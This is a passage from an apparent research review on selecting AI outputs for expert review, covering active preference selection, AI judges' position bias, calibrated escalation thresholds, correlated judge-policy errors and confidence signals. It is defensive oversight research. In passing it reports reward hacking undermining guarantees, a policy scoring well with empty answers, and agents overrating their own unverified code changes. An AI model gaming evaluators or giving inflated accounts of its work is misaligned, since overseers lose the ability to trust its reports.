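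*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares selection rules more cleanly. For each prompt, the researchers collected responses from 30 open models of different sizes and used each rule to pick two answers. A large AI judge scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. An ensemble of small heads estimated the rewards and their uncertainty. The researchers applied every rule to the same prompts, then trained a new reward model and a new policy on each rule's pairs.

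Here is an example of how their rules differ, with four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Margin of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | ±0.3 |
| B | 1.8 | ±0.4 |
| C | −1.0 | ±0.5 |
| D | 0 | ±2.0 |

Infomax picks C and D, because the chance that a reviewer prefers D could be anywhere between 18% and 97%. Double Thompson sampling looks for the best answer and most often picks A and B. DeltaUCB, one of two rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, picks the pair whose rewards could differ most. Here that is A and D, since A's reward could be as high as 2.3 and D's as low as −2.0. Their other rule, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws rewards at random from the model's range of uncertainty, picks the answer with the highest reward, and pairs it with the answer that has the lowest reward in another draw.

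The next table shows the improvement over the untrained models. RewardBench 2 measures the reward model, and the last column gives the DPO-trained policy's average across four benchmarks. All scores run from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 in the reward model's score and 0.008 in the policy's as noise.

| Rule | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
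| Infomax | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Best and worst answer, after the judge scores all 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, no labels | +0.100 | +0.137 |

In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, infomax was no better than random selection for reward models and worse for policies. Double Thompson sampling was worse for both, although it did best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' earlier experiments. The studies' different goals probably explain this. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried to find the best of 100 answers, which depends on telling good answers apart. Melikidze and colleagues used benchmarks that measure quality more broadly, and comparing two strong answers gives little evidence about that.

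DeltaUCB picks some pairs because the reward model is uncertain about them, and others because the reward gap is plainly wide. In the example, the model could not have labelled the pair itself, because its uncertainty about D means the chance that a reviewer prefers A could be anywhere from 43% to 99%. DeltaUCB's success therefore need not contradict the point that an expert adds little on pairs with wide reward gaps.

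The best data for training the policy, shown in the last row of the table, required no judge, expert or otherwise. It came from pairing an answer by Qwen3 32B with one by Qwen3 0.6B and assuming that the larger model's answer was better. This method works for DPO on common topics, where the larger model is better. It did much worse than random selection for reward models, and it lost much of its advantage with two alternatives to DPO.

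The savings were also larger for policies than for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs, while reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset, a saving of about a third. More than half of the policy's gain over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares the answers. On GSM8K, which has checkable answers, double reversed Thompson sampling scored 3.1 points higher than random selection, and DeltaUCB scored 1.6 points higher.

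### Side by side

| Study | The rule chose from | Source of labels | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 existing pairs per label | People | No significant gain |
| Adikari and colleagues | Existing clips, ten candidates per label | Simulated teachers | Small gain |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and the policy's answers to them | Reward models and AI judges | Higher win rate in 10 of 27 settings |
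| Xu and colleagues | Prompts and the policy's answers to them | GPT-5 with correct answers | Higher accuracy in 5 of 6 settings |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 answers to each prompt | Simulated reviewer | Large gain, without a figure for labels saved |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 answers to each prompt | AI judge | Worse with some rules, 3 to 6 points better with the two new ones (reward models) |

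### Testing the explanations for failure

Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed because it favoured pairs on which people disagree, where any one label is close to random. This fits several of the other results. Rules that compared two strong answers did badly in Melikidze and colleagues' study, and the rule with narrow gaps did well when GPT-5 had the correct answers and so made few mistakes. But label noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gleave and Irving's variance rule should avoid such pairs and it also failed. Selection also still helped in Asghari and colleagues' simulation, even though the simulated reviewer gave noisy labels.

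The best explanation for Gleave and Irving's result is that their models' uncertainty estimates were poor at identifying wrong predictions, which the researchers measured. Models with shared pretraining can still guide selection. Asghari and colleagues' 100 heads all shared one language model, and their disagreement was useful. The results may differ because the tasks do. Choosing between 16 pairs from different prompts requires knowing which predictions are wrong, while choosing two of 16 answers to one prompt can succeed just by avoiding duplicates. No study has run the same ensemble on both tasks.

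Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretraining leaves selection little to do. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K, where their methods ended within 1.3 points of each other with the stronger policy and 9 points apart with the weaker one. But the stronger policy started at 88%, which left little room for any method to improve. On WebInstruct, where the same policy started at 36%, the rule with narrow gaps beat random selection by 8.4 points. The room left on the task matters more than the strength of the model, but it isn't sufficient, since the stronger policy started at 69% on MATH and selection gained nothing.

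The variety of the pool matters too. Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues tested rules that prefer wide gaps, with opposite results. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote all the answers, and most were probably of similar quality. Melikidze and colleagues had answers from 30 models, some far better than others, so a rule could find real differences in quality.

The results don't show that selection needs a larger budget to beat random selection, though a model trained on a few hundred labels may estimate its own uncertainty poorly. Xu and colleagues found gains with 1,200 labels, and Gleave and Irving found none with 4,096. A small budget does make a test less reliable, because small differences in accuracy are easy to miss.

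Uncertainty rules can favour outliers, meaning garbled or bizarre items. None of these studies counted them, but Gleave and Irving's procedure limits how many could be chosen. The rule picked one comparison from a random group of 16, so if one pair in a thousand was an outlier, at most 1.6% of the chosen pairs could be outliers. Outliers could explain the failure only if they were common. If one pair in twenty was an outlier, they could make up 56% of the chosen pairs.

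The policy that won 70% of its comparisons with empty answers shows how misleading a weak evaluator can be. Such an evaluator can hide a real gain or produce a false one, so we can learn little about selection from some of Oh and colleagues' results. This problem is smaller in their six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, and random selection won all of them. The evaluator is a bigger concern in Asghari and colleagues' study, where a simulated reviewer both supplied the labels and measured success. A method that learned the simulator's quirks faster than the baseline would look more efficient, whether or not people would prefer its answers.

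### What the successful comparisons share

In the two studies with the largest gains, the rule chose two answers to each prompt from a pool of 16 or 30, and the reward model guiding it learned from new labels throughout. Because every prompt got one label, the rule couldn't spend most of the labels on a few odd prompts. Xu and colleagues' results show that choosing among prompts can also work, at least when the questions have correct answers, the labeller knows them, and the policy can still improve a lot.

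In every comparison here where selection beat random choice, the labels came from AI judges, simulated reviewers or an AI with an answer key, not from people. The only study in the table that used human choices found no gain, and in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, active selection did not help with crowd workers' labels either. Human reviewers might reduce the benefit of selection because they disagree more, or because they tire of the hard comparisons that selection rules tend to choose. The evidence can't separate these causes, since none of the six studies ran the same rule on the same pool with both human and non-human labels. Each study also tested only a few rules (Oh and colleagues tested one), and none tried to estimate directly how much a label would change the model.

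A team could test a selection rule on its own experts' labels, but the test also uses up labels. Suppose two reward models, one trained on chosen pairs and one on random pairs, disagree on 20% of the test pairs. Detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy then takes about 2,000 labels on randomly drawn test pairs, since the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.2/2000}=0.01$. Differences between training runs add further noise. A team with a budget of 3,000 expert labels would use more labels on the test than the rule could save. A project that will collect 100,000 labels has enough for the test and should run it before committing the rest of the budget.

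## Disagreement between AI judges, and between a judge and the policy

A committee of reward models takes training data and computing time to build. A team can instead collect verdicts from existing AI judges and send the expert the outputs on which the verdicts conflict. Such conflicts can arise in several ways:

- Several judges compare the same two answers and don't all pick the same one. Five judges can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the vote gives only three levels of priority.
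- One judge reverses its verdict when the team swaps the order of the answers or rewords the instructions.
- A judge rejects the answer that the policy gave, or prefers a different answer from the one the policy considers most likely.

### Swapping the answers and rewording the prompt

Many AI judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn the swap test into an uncertainty score. They compute the judge's probability that answer A is better, once with A shown first and once with A shown second, and average the two. The score is the entropy of that average. Here are three invented pairs:

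| Pair | P(A better), A first | P(A better), A second | Average | Does the verdict flip? | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | No | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No | 0.97 |

A plain swap test flags only pair 2, where the judge shows position bias. The entropy score gives the same priority to pair 3, where the judge is undecided. Equal priority is probably right for choosing what to review, because the judge has no reliable verdict on either pair.

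Badshah and colleagues tested the score with four open judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,000 human comparisons from each of three benchmarks. They measured each score by its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Entropy after swapping scored 0.69 to 0.82 and beat the plain swap test for every judge and benchmark. The judges' stated confidence was useless here too, at 0.45 to 0.50. But for the largest judge, Llama 3.1 70B, swapping improved the AUROC by less than 0.01 over the probability from a single reading. The second reading helped the smaller judges more, and it also made their verdicts more accurate.

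Rewording works similarly. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) prompts one judge five times, each time with a few example comparisons labelled by a different human annotator, and averages the judge's probabilities. This method, called Simulated Annotators, raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. With random labels on the examples, it still reached 0.71, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people. On Reddit summaries, random labels gave almost no gain and real labels gave a small one.

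### Setting a threshold that keeps a promise

Once every verdict has a confidence score, the team accepts the judge's verdicts above a threshold and sends the rest to a stronger judge or an expert. To set the threshold, the team collects a calibration set of pairs with human labels and counts, for each possible threshold, how many verdicts the team would accept and how many of those contradict the human choice.

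Choosing the loosest confidence threshold that meets the target error rate on the calibration set often fails on new data, because some thresholds meet the target by luck. Jung and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. With a target of 85% agreement, only 54% of 1,000 trials met the target on new data. When they instead assumed that the judge's confidence was accurate and accepted every judgment above 0.85, 0.1% of trials met the target.

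Jung and colleagues therefore replace the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate the team will tolerate and $\delta$ the chance it accepts of missing that target. The method starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step while the bound stays at or below $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold $\lambda$ satisfies

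$$P(\text{judge agrees with human}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

Suppose $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and a strict threshold accepts 100 calibration verdicts, of which 4 are wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is about 7.8%, so the method moves on to a looser threshold, which accepts 200 verdicts, of which 15 are wrong. The observed error rate is 7.5%, but the upper bound is about 10.5%, so the method stops and keeps the stricter threshold.

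The same procedure can set thresholds for a chain of judges. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, passed doubtful pairs to GPT-3.5, and passed those still in doubt to GPT-4 Turbo. With 500 calibration labels and a target of 85% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena, the chain gave a verdict on 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91.0% of trials. GPT-4 Turbo decided only 17.5% of the accepted pairs. When it judged every pair on its own, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the method doesn't depend on which judge a team uses.

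The chain declined the other 36.8%, which would go to the expert. In another test, with a 90% target, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels on some pairs. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on the declined pairs, compared with 90.2% on the accepted ones, so the expert's queue would hold a larger share of ambiguous pairs.

Badshah and colleagues use a different rule. Their threshold is the loosest one that satisfies

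$$\text{errors}-\alpha\times\text{accepted verdicts}\ \le\ -1$$

on the calibration set. With a 10% target, the rule allows 9 errors among 100 accepted verdicts and 19 among 200. It would therefore accept the threshold with 15 errors among 200 that Jung and colleagues' method turns down.

It is looser because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate at or below 10% on average over the calibration sets a team might have drawn, whereas Jung and colleagues' method limits the chance that the team's own calibration set gives a bad threshold. In the experiments with a 10% target, the average error rates over 1,000 random splits were 9.7% to 9.9%, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%. A team that calibrates only once and needs to rely on the result should prefer the stricter guarantee.

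The number of pairs people must review depends on the judge and the target. With a 10% target, Qwen2.5 7B could decide 25% of the pairs on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, and Llama 3.1 70B could decide 54%. With a 5% target, they could decide only 2% and 7%, so an expert would have to review nearly everything. On RewardBench, a set of pairs for testing reward models, Llama 3.1 70B could decide 94% with a 10% target.

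Badshah and colleagues report accepting up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a baseline with the same target. The baseline used the judge's probability from a single reading as its confidence score, and its rule omitted the $-1$. Omitting the $-1$ can only loosen the threshold, so the gain must come from the swapped readings, not the calibration.

The results also allow an estimate of capture rate. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on 23.3% of pairs after swapping. It accepted 54.3% of its verdicts, and 9.8% of those were wrong, which accounts for 5.3 of the 23.3 percentage points. The 45.7% of pairs it declined therefore contained about 77% of its errors, a lift of 1.7 over random selection.

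### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees require the new pairs to come from the same source as the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tried a mild violation, calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the target still held in over 90% of trials. Reward hacking makes a policy in training a harder case. Badshah and colleagues say such strategic behaviour could weaken their guarantee. A team that uses a threshold during training needs to check it against fresh human labels on recent outputs.

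The guarantees also cover only the average error rate over accepted verdicts. Suppose 5% of these verdicts concern drug doses and half of those are wrong, while 7.5% of the others are wrong. The overall error rate is 9.6%, so the threshold meets a 10% target despite the high error rate on doses. A verdict counts as wrong here if it differs from the recorded human choice, which on Chatbot Arena comes from a member of the public.

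### When the judge contradicts the policy

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The judge picks the right answer 80% of the time and the policy 90% of the time, and an expert who never makes mistakes reviews every question on which they disagree. The number of errors the expert finds depends on how often both models are wrong about the same question.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Questions to review | Judge's errors found | Policy's errors found |
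|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 260 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Partly shared | 60 | 180 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Policy wrong only where the judge is | 100 | 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |

If a judge gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the policy gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of the questions, and reviewing those finds 90% of the judge's errors. If the policy is wrong only where the judge is, they disagree on 10%, and reviewing those finds half of the judge's errors.

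The last column matters more to someone who wants to catch bad outputs. In the bottom row, the policy answered every question in the queue correctly, so the expert finds none of its errors. Reviewing 100 random questions would find about 10 errors. In that case, selecting by disagreement is worse than random selection for checking the policy, although it is still useful for correcting the judge.

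The queue is also shortest in the row where it works worst. The two models are equally accurate in all three rows, so a low rate of disagreement could reflect shared errors rather than quality. A team could find out which by spending part of its expert budget on a random sample of outputs.

### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

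This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the number of shared errors needed for the table above. It does show how many of those errors stay hidden when a question has more than two options. At HELM's rate, the models would disagree on about 40% of these questions because they chose different wrong answers, and they would agree on the other 60%, which an expert would never see.

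Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

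More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The questions may explain part of this, since those that good models still miss probably include many with one tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Whatever the cause, if a team switches to a more accurate judge, a larger share of the judge's remaining errors may match the policy's.

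Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure overlap after allowing for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Their starting point is an older formula:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

For the judge and the policy above, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, so $\kappa$ is 0, 0.31 and 0.62 for the rows of the table. Goel and colleagues extend the formula to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the models' probabilities.

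They then had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but the small model got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version. If the small model was about as accurate in free text, the judge approved at least 30 of the 59 wrong answers in every hundred, and an expert who saw only the answers the judge rejected would miss at least half of the errors.

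Goel and colleagues also report that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies cover models released before mid-2025, and it is an open question how much the newest models' errors overlap.

### Two legal exams

Judges can agree on a verdict that experts would dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock bar exam. All the graders had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer. The table shows four of the essays, with scores out of ten from the examiners and three leading judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

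| Essay | Examiners | Gap between highest and lowest | Judges | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1, 7, 8 | 7 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 | 0.5 |
| C2 | 1, 7, 7 | 6 | 7, 5.5, 7 | 1.5 |
| C3 | 2, 6, 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 | 0.5 |
| C10 | 6, 6, 7 | 1 | 7, 4, 6 | 3 |

In essays C1 to C3, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decides the case. The rules give 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, with no guidance on which applies here. All three judges noticed the missing section and gave a score in the middle or just above it.

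Ranking the 15 essays by how far these judges disagree would put C10 first, although the examiners nearly agreed on it, and C1 and C3 last. None of the 26 judges reproduced the strict examiner's scores on the disputed essays, and 22 of them scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Adding more judges to the vote would therefore not have revealed the dispute.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues blame the usual practice of choosing the judge that agrees best with a group of human graders. On a disputed question, this favours judges that share the majority's reading. The evidence is thin, because the dispute concerns three answers to one question. On the other 12 essays, the examiners agreed with one another almost as well as the judges did.

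Sending C1 to one examiner wouldn't settle its score either, because the score would depend on the examiner. Two examiners picked at random would disagree two times out of three. As with other unclear guidelines, the solution is to write a clearer rule.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model, take the 2025 exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The official committee graded the written judgments, and none of the models passed that part. The study's only AI judge, GPT-4o, also graded judgments, using eight criteria taken from the committee's documents, with 60 of the 100 points for use of the law and analysis of the facts. Its grades often differed from the committee's.

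The paper lists wrong citations and weak legal argument among the models' main faults, and a judge needs to know the law to spot them. The judge, GPT-4o, also comes from the same company as one of the candidates. A second judge might have exposed some of the bad grades by disagreeing with the first, but the committee's own grades were the only reliable check.

### Escalation inside training

The studies so far graded finished answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, who are not the group behind CoAct, tested escalation while a policy was learning. A cheap reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, compared pairs of answers. When its uncertainty about a pair exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, gave the verdict instead. The uncertainty score was

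$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$ is the variance of the predicted reward gap (written $x^\top\Sigma x$ earlier) and $\lambda$ is now a scaling constant. The rule therefore targets ignorance. Xu and colleagues compared it with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs escalated | Accuracy, uncertain pairs escalated | Accuracy, random pairs escalated |
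|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Escalating the most uncertain quarter of RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave two-thirds of the improvement from having it judge every pair. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small content errors in attractively styled responses, escalating a similar share gave 43% of the improvement. On RewardBench's safety questions, escalating by uncertainty was slightly less accurate than escalating at random at the larger budgets.

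The uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. With 24% of RewardBench escalated, the whole evaluation took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 with random ones. Escalating uncertain pairs was still the better use of time, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random escalation took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. Experts probably need longer for hard pairs too, so a fixed number of expert hours will cover fewer of them than the average time per pair suggests.

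The benefit was much smaller in the policies that Xu and colleagues then trained. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy trained without escalation won 28.1% of comparisons. Escalating uncertain pairs raised this to between 28.9% and 29.8%, depending on the threshold, while escalating random pairs gave 26.5% to 28.5%. Calling a more accurate judge on random pairs shouldn't make a policy worse than calling none, so the random results below 28.1% suggest that chance can move the score by a point or more. Escalating uncertain pairs beat random escalation by 1.2 to 2.4 points, and the paper gives no error bars for this difference. On MT-Bench, random escalation did slightly better than escalating uncertain pairs at the smallest budget and worse at the others.

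Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and retraining the reward model on their labels, but they didn't test this. Even the strictest threshold they used in training flagged 7,668 pairs, which would take an expert about 640 hours to label at five minutes each. A team with fewer hours could start with the flagged pairs on which DeepSeek-R1 disagrees with the reward model, but it would miss the errors that both models make.

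## The policy's own confidence and the consistency of its answers

An AI judge adds cost and may make the same mistakes as the policy. Developers also use five signals from the policy's own outputs as evidence of which answers are wrong.

| Signal | How developers compute it | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Take the average or the minimum of the probabilities that the policy gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote | Almost none, but needs access to the probabilities |
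| Stated confidence | Ask the policy to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer | A few extra tokens |
| P(True) | Show the policy its answer in a separate prompt, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True" | One short call |
| Agreement, or self-consistency | Sample several answers and compute the share that match the most common one | Several full answers |
| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups | Several full answers, plus comparisons between them |

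The average of an answer's token probabilities is usually a geometric mean, because a plain product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.31, the geometric mean is 0.74 and the minimum is 0.4. When a provider hides the probabilities, a team can still estimate P(True) by asking the policy several times whether its answer is true and counting how often it replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes this variant.

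### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning and ignores differences in wording, such as "glasses" and "spectacles". *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that two sampled answers belong in the same group if a language model trained to recognise implication classifies each as implying the other. The score is the entropy of the distribution of sampled answers across the groups.

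Suppose a team asks the policy ten times which city was Brazil's capital before Brasília. The policy answers "Rio de Janeiro" four times, "It was Rio de Janeiro" three times, "Salvador" twice and "São Paulo" once. Counting each wording separately gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning combines the two Rio de Janeiro wordings, which gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.16 bits. For ten answers grouped this way, entropy ranges from 0 bits if they all have the same meaning to 3.32 bits if they all have different meanings.

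The result depends on how strict the grouping is. If one of the seven answers had been "Rio de Janeiro, until 1960", it would imply the shorter answers, but they wouldn't imply the date. A strict test would put it in its own group and raise the entropy to 1.57 bits, even though the policy's answer to the question would be the same.

### Ranking and calibration

Scores that are far too high can still rank answers well, as Gulati and Wunder pointed out. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine problems (10%). Its forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.71, and the 17 problems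 with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the nine successes. With so few successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

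Overconfidence harms a ranking by confidence when it differs between kinds of task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models in a preregistered study. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

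Suppose a pool holds 1,000 easy answers, 95% of them right, and 1,000 hard answers, 60% of them right, and the policy's stated confidence is about 85% for both. A review queue of 100 answers chosen by confidence would then contain about 50 of each kind and 22 or 23 errors. Picking 100 hard answers at random would find about 40 errors. A team with a mixed pool should therefore check the policy's accuracy on each kind of task before comparing confidence scores across them.

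Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models, scored 0.367, so a newer model isn't always better calibrated.

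### Factual questions, exams and mathematics

On short factual questions, stated confidence is a fairly weak signal. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.67, compared with 0.57 for the probability of the answer and 0.92 for a probe on the model's internal activations. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which tests small models such as Gemma 7B, semantic entropy scored 0.72 to 0.79 on three sets of factual questions, while P(True) scored 0.60 to 0.67. A team that can read the activations and has some labelled answers should therefore try a probe first, as Gulati and Wunder's results on school mathematics also suggest.

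For exam questions and mathematics, the best option was to average two signals, the agreement between a model's answers and its stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Tasks | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Agreement, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers | Both, 8 answers |
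|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Science, health, economics and engineering | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Humanities, including law | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Law alone | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Using a combined score on two answers did better in every group than using agreement alone on eight. In law, however, no signal exceeded 0.68, which is a problem for selecting legal answers for review because lawyers' time is expensive.

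A signal can also reverse when a team changes a setting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode on and off. A high probability for the final answer predicted that the answer was right with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on. A team that turned reasoning on and kept sending low-probability answers for review would have sent the expert the answers more likely to be right.

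### Code

Two programs can do the same thing without sharing a line of code, so grouping programs by meaning is harder than grouping sentences. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, found that models trained to recognise implication between sentences couldn't tell different programs apart and put most of them in one group. As a result, semantic entropy was close to zero for both correct and incorrect programs.

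A language model replaced the implication test and judged whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. On 1,055 Python problems, with programs from five OpenAI and Google models released in 2024 and 2025, entropy over the groups of programs judged equivalent had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Scores based on token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.80. The entropy score required ten extra programs per problem.

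*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) runs every program on the same inputs and puts two programs in the same group only if all their outputs match, including any errors. The method needs test inputs but not their correct outputs.

### Long agentic work

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. A second copy of the same model then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

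| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved | AUROC after the work | AUROC before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With 100 tasks per model, the estimates that the models gave after finishing the work were not statistically distinguishable from chance. The estimates they gave before starting, based on the task description and the existing code, were slightly better. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the estimate whether or not it works. When they told the reviewing copy to look for bugs first, the AUROC rose to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but fell to 0.55 for GPT. None of these differences was statistically significant.

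Stated confidence worked much better on research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step predicted whether the answer was correct with an average AUROC of 0.85, and usually beat scores based on eight complete runs. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60. The agents often dropped one line of search for another, so confidence in an abandoned search predicted little about the final answer. Stated confidence is therefore most useful to an expert once the agent finishes, and is little help to an organisation that wants to stop failing runs early.

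The difference between the two studies probably comes from what an agent can check. For one question in the research study, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Once it had a name, it could check each clue, and its stated confidence rose from 55% to 95%. In the software study, the reviewing copies could read the code but not run it.

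Training may also improve early signals. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to predict whether its current attempt will succeed, using the results of its own attempts as labels. It reports that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal.

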